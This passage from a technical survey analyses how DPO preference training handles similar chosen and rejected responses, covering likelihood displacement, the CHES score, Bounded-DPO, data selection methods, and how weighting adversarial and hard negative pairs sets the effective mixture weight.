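Even while the scale is large, the update may not raise the chosen response's probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on a single pair, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$
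$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is the product of the gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and it is large when they point the same way. For illustration, let the chosen gradient have length 1 and the rejected one length 1.2. In units of $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, the changes are:

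| Cosine between the gradients | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (unlike responses) | +0.76 | −1.20 | +1.96 |
| 0.9 (similar responses) | −0.08 | −0.36 | +0.28 |

When the responses are similar, the margin still grows, but a seventh as fast, and both responses now lose probability. If the two lengths were swapped, both would gain probability. The probabilities of similar responses tend to move together, and DPO controls only the difference between them.

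The gradients resemble each other because the same parts of the model produce both responses. At each position, the model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. After the shared sentence about the sale price, the two coat answers describe nearly the same calculation, so their hidden vectors should be similar. Training pushes up the probability of the chosen answer's tokens and pushes down the probability of the rejected answer's tokens, and these two adjustments interfere because the vectors are similar.

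Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this can happen with a single prompt and one-word responses. They trained OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". They trace this to the output vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. DPO moves the model's hidden vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, presumably including their negative meaning, and the resulting direction can point toward "Yes".

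For longer responses they derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score is the bracket for the chosen response above, with its sign reversed and the gradients replaced by hidden vectors, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. It is an approximation because the derivation treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and weights every position equally.

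The CHES score predicted displacement well when Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. Chosen responses gained probability at low levels and lost more of it as the level rose. Edit distance did not predict displacement, so limiting it, as Juneja and colleagues do for rewritten steps, is a poor way to control this risk. Length matters more, because hidden vectors nearly always have positive inner products with one another and a longer rejected response adds more of these products to the score. Adversarial responses longer than the chosen ones may be harmful for this reason alone.

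The best-known result concerns safety. Razin and colleagues used two models to generate a pair of responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They marked refusals as chosen and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same type. DPO on these pairs reduced the share of training prompts refused from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar results on held-out prompts. More than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the chosen one, and the probability moved to answers that complied.

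Refusal rates rose instead of falling when the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more made the rates fall again, so this filtering has to discard at least 85 per cent of the data. The pairs in this experiment were ordinary responses of almost equal quality, whereas the rejected response in a good adversarial pair contains a real error. An adversarial method that asks a generator for subtly worse refusals would come closest to repeating the experiment.

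Later work has confirmed the effect more firmly than the explanation for it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that average chosen and rejected probabilities also fell on test data, so the effect is not a quirk of the training pairs. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards during DPO training of a model that handles images and text. The chosen response's reward rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. This case is milder than the refusals, because a reward of +2 means the chosen response was still more probable than at the start of training.

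*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies interference between pairs as another cause, since lowering the probability of a rejected response to one prompt can also lower the probability of similar responses to other prompts. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes the drop to the implicit reward, which lacks a normalising term and cannot fully account for responses outside the data. This could be true alongside the account based on similarity, since that account concerns which pairs lose probability and this one concerns why the loss function allows it.

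*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) analyses the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which can be written as a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. To resist displacement, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. DPO's penalty, $t\log t$, has its minimum at about 0.37, where a response has lost almost two thirds of its reference probability. A new loss that meets the condition reduced displacement, but the proof shows only that the condition is necessary, and the main experiments use one model and one dataset.

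If the gradient terms for near-identical chosen and rejected responses mostly cancel, training might work better with rejected responses to which the policy assigns lower probability. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming problems in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They fine-tuned each model on correct solutions from GPT-4o, then applied DPO with another GPT-4o solution as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent when they took the rejected programs from a one-billion-parameter Llama instead of the original version of the same model.

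Smaller models' programs differ in many ways, so Cai and colleagues also varied likelihood within each source. They drew a fixed pool of wrong programs from each and favoured either the more or the less likely ones under the reference model. Favouring the less likely programs gave modestly higher scores for every source. With programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 63.14 per cent for the less likely programs and 61.88 per cent for the more likely ones. They illustrate the difference with a task that asks for the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the main idea wrong, while one that returns the largest number but never anything below zero shares the main idea with the right answer and fails only on lists of negative numbers.

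This finding seems to contradict Lahlou and colleagues, who found that rejected steps from a weak model sometimes lowered maths accuracy. One difference is that Cai and colleagues verified that every rejected program was wrong, while a weak model may get a single arithmetic step right. The kind of unlikely text also matters. Rejected programs that the researchers moved to unrelated prompts still worked better than gibberish of the same length, so some of the benefit came from the text being code rather than from a particular mistake.

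### When the rejected response dominates

Displacement depends on how the two gradients overlap, but the DPO loss also treats the two responses unequally. Cho and colleagues illustrate this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Doubling the chosen probability to 0.8 widens the margin by $\log 2$, and so does halving the rejected one to 0.05. After that, the chosen probability can rise only to 1, while the rejected one can keep halving and widen the margin each time.

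They also point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. This somewhat overstates the practical danger, because training changes the probabilities through the logits, and the factor cancels in the gradient with respect to the logits. The asymmetry still appears in training, though. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO, but the rejected one fell much faster.

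Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a blend:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = a\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The share $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the mixture weight between clean and adversarial pairs, although Cho and colleagues also call it $\lambda$. However far the policy lowers the rejected response, the blend stays above $(1-a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. This gives a guarantee for the chosen response. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so if the loss on the pair never rises, then

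$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Substituting the smallest possible value of the blend gives $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \ge (1-a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$. With $a = 0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half of its initial probability. This is guaranteed only when training on a single pair, because with thousands of pairs the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, and that pair is likely to be a hard one.

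The same cap limits what the method can do about a convincing mistake. With $a = 0.5$, lowering the rejected response can add at most $\log 2$, about 0.7, to the margin, and the rest must come from raising the chosen one. In the table's example of similar responses, Bounded-DPO's first step would raise the chosen log-probability by 0.46, which avoids displacement, but it would also raise the log-probability of the rejected £80 answer by 0.36.

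On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 25.25 for DPO, and 74.28 with a seven-billion-parameter one, against 72.73. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 29.95 with Bounded-DPO and 27.45 with DPO. Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every value of $a$ tested, and 0.5 worked best. These results are encouraging, but they come from one run per configuration on ordinary preference data, so they don't establish how the method handles adversarial pairs.

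An older remedy adds a likelihood term, which trains the model directly to write the chosen response. This changes the chosen response's coefficient in the gradient from $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the added term. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the common choice $\alpha = 1$, the added term is 20 times as large as DPO's own coefficient on the first step, and the ratio grows as the margin $m$ widens, so training becomes mostly imitation of the chosen responses. Cho and colleagues found that the term helped on IFEval but slightly lowered the GSM8K score, to 26.91. Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the fall in refusals, but that filtering raised refusal rates more.

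DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference model. In a toy problem, Cho and colleagues found that the penalty stopped this fall but did little to raise the probability. DPO-Positive scored 29.04 on GSM8K, second to Bounded-DPO.

### Leaving hard pairs out, or training on them differently

Developers can change which pairs the loss applies to instead of changing the loss itself. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model. To measure difficulty, they trained models with DPO on one half of the data and calculated the loss on each pair in the other half, then repeated this with different splits. Models took longest to learn the pairs with a high loss, and the order was much the same across models and training runs.

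Gao and colleagues found that adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 per cent in experiments with four models. Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40 per cent did not help, nor did changing the learning rate or mixing in random pairs. They conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. However, reversing the labels is a limited test, because if a quarter of them were wrong, it would correct that quarter and make the rest wrong.

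The best share of the data to keep, starting with the easiest pairs, rose with model size, from 64 per cent for a three-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. A pair that harms a small model may therefore help a larger one, and the difficulty of adversarial pairs needs to suit the policy.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5 to 28.9 per cent. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, rose from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent. They warn that the method favours longer responses, and a later comparison suggests that this matters.

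Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* while testing another approach. The margin in their title is the gap between the two responses' quality ratings, not DPO's margin. Their method, MixDPO (unrelated to the January 2026 method of the same name), sorts pairs by this gap and applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then trains on the remaining 7,387 pairs by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the chosen response. The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback.

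| Training | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| Plain DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs selected by CHES | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 |
| MixDPO, rating gap below 0.5 counts as hard | 14.42 | 36.65 |
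| MixDPO, rating gap below 1 counts as hard | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| MixDPO, rating gap below 1.5 counts as hard | 3.80 | 2.61 |

Selective DPO nearly doubles plain DPO's raw win rate here but does not improve the length-controlled one, so much of its advantage may come from longer responses. The likelihood term, DPO-Positive and CHES filtering, all designed to prevent displacement, score below plain DPO. Pang and colleagues ran these methods themselves and report no tuning for them, so the size of the gaps may mean little. But the ranking fits a remark by Razin and colleagues that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following. Preventing displacement is more clearly worthwhile where the lost probability would go to dangerous or wrong responses.

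MixDPO's own gain is fragile. At a threshold of 1.5, about half the pairs go to supervised training, and the raw win rate drops below that of the model before any preference training. When the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of pairs with the next hardest to simulate noisy ratings, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42 to 8.72, slightly below plain DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, MixDPO scored 16.6 per cent and plain DPO scored 20.4. In their ablation, however, supervised training on the hard pairs raised the length-controlled rate compared with discarding them, without lowering the raw rate much.

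Adversarial pairs fit this recipe badly. A small rating gap in UltraFeedback often means that the two responses are about equally good. In the coat pair, one answer is right and the other wrong, but a judge that misses the error might rate them almost the same, and the recipe would then send the pair to supervised training. The policy would be trained on the £75 solution but never against the £80 one, which the generator was built to supply.

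## How the weight between clean and adversarial pairs is chosen

Adding adversarial pairs to a dataset implicitly sets the mixture weight $\lambda$, their share of the total loss. Their share of the gradient usually differs from $\lambda$ and changes during training.

### Counts, weights and the share of the gradient

Suppose a dataset has $n_c$ clean pairs, each counted once, and $n_a$ adversarial pairs, each with its loss multiplied by $w$. Then

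$$\lambda = \frac{w\,n_a}{w\,n_a + n_c}$$

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to their preference data. With 80,000 clean pairs and $w = 1$, this gives a $\lambda$ of 0.012. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 requires either setting $w = 20$ or keeping $w = 1$ and using 20 copies of each adversarial pair or generating 19,000 new ones.

The three routes still train the policy differently. New pairs can add new mistakes, while copying or upweighting existing pairs repeats the same mistakes and any habits of the generator. A large weight also makes training uneven. About two-thirds of random batches of 32 pairs would contain no adversarial pair, and in a batch with exactly one, that pair would account for 39 per cent of the loss weight. Copies spread the same extra weight over many steps, and the scale $\sigma(-\beta m)$ can fall between copies as the policy learns the pair. Putting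 six or seven adversarial pairs in every batch of 32 also gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.2, and no batch is left without adversarial pairs.

To turn $\lambda$ into a share of the gradient, let $S_a$ and $S_c$ be the mean scales on adversarial and clean pairs. If the gradients are otherwise equally long, the adversarial share is

$$G = \frac{\lambda S_a}{\lambda S_a + (1-\lambda) S_c}$$

On the first step both scales are 0.5, so $G$ equals $\lambda$. Clean pairs are usually easier, so their scale should fall sooner. If $\lambda = 0.2$ and the mean scale is 0.5 on adversarial pairs but 0.1 on clean ones, adversarial pairs have a fifth of the loss weight but supply 56 per cent of the gradient ($G = 0.56$).

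Equal length is a generous assumption, because the gradients of similar responses partly cancel. In the earlier example of two gradients with lengths 1 and 1.2, their difference has length 1.4 when the responses are unlike and 0.53 when they are similar. Using those lengths for clean and adversarial pairs changes the shares considerably:

| Stage of training, with $\lambda = 0.2$ | Adversarial share, equal lengths | Adversarial share, lengths 0.53 and 1.4 |
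|---|---|---|
| First step (both scales 0.5) | 20% | 9% |
| Clean pairs mostly learned (scales 0.5 and 0.1) | 56% | 32% |

The adversarial share rises about threefold either way, and the share falls back if the policy later learns the adversarial pairs as well. The direction of the gradients also matters, because gradients that point different ways cancel when the optimiser averages them. If a generator keeps making one kind of mistake, the gradients from its pairs mostly point the same way, so those pairs may move the policy more than the table suggests.

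Developers can measure the scales during training, because the loss calculation already produces every margin. Assuming equal lengths, they would have to lower $\lambda$ to about 0.05 to hold the adversarial share at 20 per cent in the second row.

False negatives make this drift more harmful. Suppose 10 per cent of the adversarial pairs contain one, and the policy is slow to learn these pairs, so their scale is 0.8 when the adversarial average is 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.2$ they account for 2 per cent of the loss weight, but about 9 per cent of the gradient once the clean scale has fallen to 0.1.

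### A fixed extra term

One way to stop the drift is to put both rejected responses into a single comparison. *Adversarial DPO* did this in 2024 for toxic replies. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ordinary dialogues and on about 8,000 dialogues that ended in an unsafe reply, each marked with a control token. For each prompt the model then wrote two ordinary replies and, with the token, one toxic one. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model labelled the ordinary replies as chosen, $y_w$, and rejected, $y_l$, and the toxic reply $y_t$ became a second response to train against. The loss for one prompt is

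$$\ell = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right] + \gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t)}\right]\right)$$

where every probability is conditional on the prompt and $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ is the frozen starting model with the control token in its input. (The main text prints $y_t$ where the first bracket needs $y_l$. The appendix has it right.) Writing $R$ for everything inside $\sigma$, the gradient is

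$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\sigma(-R)\,\big[(\beta+\gamma)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]$$

The researchers used $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, so the toxic reply has 40 per cent of the downward coefficient at every step, however easy or hard it is.

The drawback is that both comparisons share one scale. If the toxic reply becomes very unlikely, $R$ grows and the policy also stops learning from the ordinary pair, even if it still ranks that pair wrongly. This could happen from the first step because the control token makes toxic replies more probable under $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ than under the policy, so the second bracket should start above zero. If it starts at 10, the initial scale is $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, instead of DPO's 0.5. Two separate losses would avoid this problem because each would have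 its own scale.

GPT-4 judged the trained models' replies on two test sets. In one, people tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful, and the other contained ordinary conversation. Replies such as "I don't know" counted as evasive. All three models in the table had the same fine-tuning on toxic dialogues.

| Training | Coherent, provoked | Evasive, provoked | Toxic, provoked | Coherent, ordinary | Evasive, ordinary |
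|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 73.8% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 89.8% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| *Adversarial DPO* | 92.6% | 33.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 2.7% |

DPO without the extra term almost eliminated toxic replies and did slightly better than the new method, with about two toxic replies to 772 provocations compared with about nine. The new loss produced more coherent and direct replies, especially in ordinary conversation, where DPO made the model noticeably worse and the new loss hardly changed it.

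That gain is hard to attribute to the toxic replies. The best DPO model used $\beta = 0.9$ and two passes through the data, while the best model with the new loss used the smaller coefficients above and four passes. Setting $\gamma$ to zero turns the new loss into DPO with $\beta = 0.3$, so a DPO run at that value is the natural control, but the paper does not report one. It also reports one run per method and no results at other values of $\gamma$. The GPT-4 judge is a further weakness, because it agreed with human annotators least on evasiveness.

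The researchers also tracked what they call the KL divergence on chosen replies. It sometimes goes below zero, which a true KL divergence cannot do, so it is probably an average log-ratio of policy to reference probability. It was −2.0 for the best DPO model and 0.06 for the best model with the new loss. If it is a log-ratio, chosen replies lost probability under DPO but kept it under the new loss, which would suggest that the new loss causes less likelihood displacement. The difference in $\beta$ could also explain the gap.

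### Weights over several rejected responses

With many rejected responses to each prompt, the choice of weight becomes a choice among negatives. The simplest loss puts all of them in one comparison with the chosen response:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s_\theta(y_w)}}{e^{s_\theta(y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_\theta(y_i)}}$$

Each rejected response gets a share of the downward push proportional to $e^{s_\theta(y_i)}$. Suppose one is convincing and 98 are obviously bad. All the implicit rewards start at zero, so the convincing response gets 1 per cent of the push. Even after its implicit reward has risen to 1 and the others have fallen to −1, it gets only 7 per cent, because there are so many obviously bad ones.

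Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, counter this with a distribution that favours harder responses. If a reward model gives rejected response $i$ a score of $r_i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

and they draw one rejected response per prompt from this distribution. Here $\gamma$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores and has nothing to do with the $\gamma$ in the toxic term. Take three rejected answers with scores of −2, 0 and 2. At $\gamma = 0$ the draw is even. At $\gamma = 1$ the highest-scoring answer comes up 87 per cent of the time, and at $\gamma = 5$ practically always. A negative $\gamma$ reverses the preference. Drawing a single response also keeps training cheap, at 64 hours against 63 for ordinary pairs and 168 for a loss over the full ranked list.

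Zou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5, changing it after every fifth of training, so the policy trains on the worst responses first and the most convincing ones last. If the five values are evenly spaced, the best and worst of the three answers above each come up in about 47 per cent of draws over the whole run, and the middle one in 7 per cent. The schedule therefore mostly affects when the policy trains on hard responses, without giving them more weight than easy ones overall.

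In one study, researchers generated 100 responses to each prompt without asking the generator to make mistakes, so these are hard negatives rather than adversarial responses. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average margin was 2.72 with their method and 0.35 with DPO, but an independent reward model gave their method 0.430 and DPO 0.431. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their method scored 0.407 and DPO 0.417.

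Twenty people rated responses to 30 questions and gave Zou and colleagues' method an average of 3.93 out of 5, against 3.82 for DPO. In comparisons on HH-RLHF judged by Qwen2.5-72B, the method's responses beat DPO's 59 per cent of the time, lost 14 per cent and tied in the rest. Zou and colleagues interpret the wider margin between chosen and rejected responses as a sign of less harmful output, but a wider margin does not necessarily mean better responses. The margin is also small for whole responses, since at their $\beta$ of 0.1, a margin of 2.72 corresponds to a 57 per cent probability for the right ordering.

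The comparison does not isolate the value of hard rejected responses. When a prompt has many responses, the DPO baseline pairs the best with the worst, so it always trains on the easiest rejected response. A baseline that drew rejected responses at random ($\gamma = 0$) would show whether the schedule helps.

The loss may also differ. One version of their formula multiplies the rejected term by $N$, the number of rejected responses. In the version meant for training, $N$ appears to cancel. If the code keeps it, a single drawn response counts for all 99, and the scale at a margin of zero is 0.99 instead of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the scale would not fall to 0.5 until the margin reached about 46, so margins would grow larger however difficult the responses were.

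An experiment by Zou and colleagues fits both explanations. When they increased the number of responses from 5 to 100, their method's margin rose from 0.60 to 2.72 and DPO's rose from 0.17 to 0.35. Adding responses makes harder negatives available, but it also increases $N$.

A high $\gamma$ causes another problem near the end of training, when almost all the pairs consist of the best and second-best of 100 responses from the same model. The second-best may be as good as the best, and the reward model's ranking between them may be little more than noise.

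### Weights for single pairs

A developer can instead give each pair its own weight. Lu and colleagues calculate these weights with MathVerifier, a program that compares a solution with a reference solution and scores it for six kinds of error: drift in meaning, missing or redundant steps, wrong order, contradictions, faulty algebra and a wrong final answer. A weighted sum of the six scores gives a wrongness score.

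In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10 per cent discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly finds a total of $10.80 but subtracts $12 from $20. Its wrongness is 0.37, including 0.25 for the wrong final answer and 0.08 for the contradiction. The pipeline keeps rejected solutions with a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear fault in structure or logic. It reduces about 600,000 solutions to about 10,000 pairs.

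Each surviving pair gets a raw weight of

$$w_{\text{raw}} = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $c$ measures the policy's confidence in the solution's final answer and $p$ is the solution's perplexity, which is higher for text that the policy finds less likely. Lu and colleagues divide by the batch average and shrink the result toward 1, so that the weight becomes $1 + 0.3\,(w_{\text{norm}} - 1)$. They then clip it to the range from 0.5 to 2. (They call the constant 0.3 $\lambda$, but it is not a mixture weight, since it only controls how much the weights differ.)

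These weights barely vary. Shrinking already keeps every weight above 0.7, so the lower limit of 0.5 never applies. A pair would need a raw weight 4.3 times the batch average to reach the upper limit, which the selected pairs cannot have if perplexity stays within the reported typical range of 5 to 150.

The formula also conflicts with how they select pairs. They choose rejected solutions in which the policy is confident, but $1-c$ and $p$ both give more weight to solutions in which it is not. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of two kinds of solution, both with a wrongness of 0.37. In the first, the policy gives the final answer a probability of 0.9 and the perplexity is 10. In the second, the figures are 0.1 and 100. The first kind gets a weight of 0.88 and the second 1.12, so the formula does not concentrate training on convincing errors. This need not be harmful, as Cai and colleagues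 found that less likely rejected programs worked slightly better.

The table gives their percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, for three 1.5-billion-parameter models. The baseline, random DPO, pairs solutions by final answer alone and weights all pairs equally.

| Starting model | MATH: before DPO | MATH: random DPO | MATH: verifier DPO | GSM8K: before DPO | GSM8K: random DPO | GSM8K: verifier DPO |
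|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Same, fine-tuned on maths | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

The verifier version beats the baseline by 1.6 to 3.0 points in all six comparisons. Standard deviations between runs are 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The pipeline as a whole works better than random pairing at this model size.

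The method changes at least three things at once: it picks harder rejected solutions, weights the pairs, and prefers chosen solutions that are coherent as well as correct. Lu and colleagues credit the focus on hard negatives, but they attribute the drop in MATH accuracy under random DPO to correct answers that rest on bad reasoning and wrong answers whose reasoning is mostly sound. Removing such pairs could help even if the remaining rejected solutions were easy. Since the weights stay so close to 1, I expect selection to matter more than weighting, but only a run on the selected pairs with equal weights could confirm this.

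The source of the solutions is also unclear, though this is a smaller concern. The paper describes them in one place as samples from the model being trained and in another as the output of a seven-billion-parameter model. If they came from the larger model, the policy may have assigned many of the rejected solutions a low probability from the start.

In *MARD*, a cleaner test from medicine, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict how two drugs interact, including the type of mechanism and which drug affects the other. Their DPO data mix two kinds of pair. In one, the rejected response gives inconsistent answers when the order of the drugs is swapped. In the other, a program takes a correct response and changes only the final answer, for example by reversing the direction of the effect. Because the reasoning is identical, the policy cannot use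 style or length to tell the two responses apart.

Each pair has the weight

$$\omega = \text{clip}\big(\Phi(y_w) - \Phi(y_l),\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is a score from a process reward model, based mainly on the weakest step of the reasoning. The researchers ran three seeds of each version and measured macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over seven types of interaction.

| Training | Macro-F1 on validation data |
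|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.651 ± 0.009 |
| DPO, all pairs weighted equally | 0.727 ± 0.014 |
| DPO, pairs drawn in proportion to $\omega$ | 0.781 ± 0.011 |
| DPO, loss multiplied by $\omega$ | 0.797 ± 0.004 |

DPO with equal weights accounts for about half of the total gain, and the weights for the other half. Most of the benefit of the weights remains when pairs are instead drawn in proportion to $\omega$ and their loss is left at full size, so it probably doesn't come mainly from the smaller gradients that weights below 1 produce. Drawing pairs has the same expected gradient direction as weighting the loss, but it gave a slightly lower score and varied nearly three times as much between seeds.

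The weights favour easy pairs, meaning those with a large difference in process reward model scores. Riyazat and colleagues argue that pairs with a small score difference benefit the policy most and should therefore stay in the data. Their formula keeps such pairs but gives them little weight, and 11.4 per cent of all pairs get zero weight. MixDPO is also cautious with small-gap pairs, but it moves them to a supervised loss instead of reducing their weight.

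Label errors may explain why this helps, because pairs with a small or negative score difference are also the most likely to contain false negatives. Dropping the 11.4 per cent and weighting the rest equally would show how much of the gain comes from removing doubtful pairs.

If the process reward model scored only the reasoning, both responses in an edited pair would get the same score, and the weight $\omega$ would be zero for exactly the pairs that the program made to be difficult. The scorer presumably also uses the final answer, but the description of the method does not explain how. The edited pairs do seem to help, since removing the edits that swap one mechanism for another lowered macro-F1 by 4.9 points.

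The comparison between weighting schemes covers only the validation data, so the size of the gain may also be specific to that data. The trained model scored 0.797 on the validation data but 0.533 on held-out pairs of familiar drugs.

Weights for single pairs also set a mixture weight, even when nobody chooses one. The general formula is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{\text{adversarial}} \omega_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} \omega_i}$$

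If half of the pairs are adversarial, with an average weight of 0.2 compared with 0.8 for the clean pairs, $\lambda$ is 0.2 rather than 0.5. A scorer that gives adversarial responses high scores will lower their share of the weight, and a better generator strengthens this effect.

### Finding a value by experiment

None of these comparisons shows how performance changes with the mixture weight. *Adversarial DPO* and Lu and colleagues each report one setting of their weights, and Zou and colleagues use one schedule for $\gamma$ in their main experiments. Riyazat and colleagues test five values of a constant $\lambda$, but this constant controls a separate supervised-training penalty that keeps predictions consistent when the drugs' positions are swapped.

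Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs to their reward model's training data made the final language model worse. This result doesn't give an optimal $\lambda$ for DPO, because they were training a reward model and because extra pairs from a repetitive generator increase both $\lambda$ and the amount of repetition.

A useful experiment would keep the pairs, the number of training steps and $\beta$ fixed and change only $w$. It would include $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and measure accuracy separately on ordinary prompts and on fresh adversarial pairs, because a gain on one could offset a loss on the other in a single average. Recording the mean scales would show whether two values of $\lambda$ gave different gradient shares. Repeating the experiment with a known number of false negatives would show how far the best value falls as labels get worse.

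Testing several values of $\lambda$ is practical for small models. Lu and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics card for a run over 10,000 pairs, so six values with three seeds each would take about three days. If runs varied as much as theirs did, with a standard deviation of about half a point, three seeds would be just enough to detect a one-point difference between two values.

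## How the mixture changes reliance on surface features

The mixture weight that gives the best accuracy may still leave the policy with a preference for long answers, or give it a new preference for short ones, because clean and adversarial pairs can have opposite surface patterns. In ordinary preference data the chosen response is often the longer one, but in adversarial pairs the rejected response may be longer because it is generated to sound convincing.

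### Core and spurious features in a linear model

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, describe each response by a fixed list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features. Core features (they call them causal) make a response better, and spurious ones, such as length or formatting, only go with the label. Training can only change how much each feature counts:

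$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

In this model $\theta$ holds one weight per feature, and every weight starts at zero. Let $d = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses. The margin is $m = \theta\cdot d$, and the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot d)$, which is logistic regression on feature differences. If the weight on length is positive after training, the policy favours longer responses regardless of their content.

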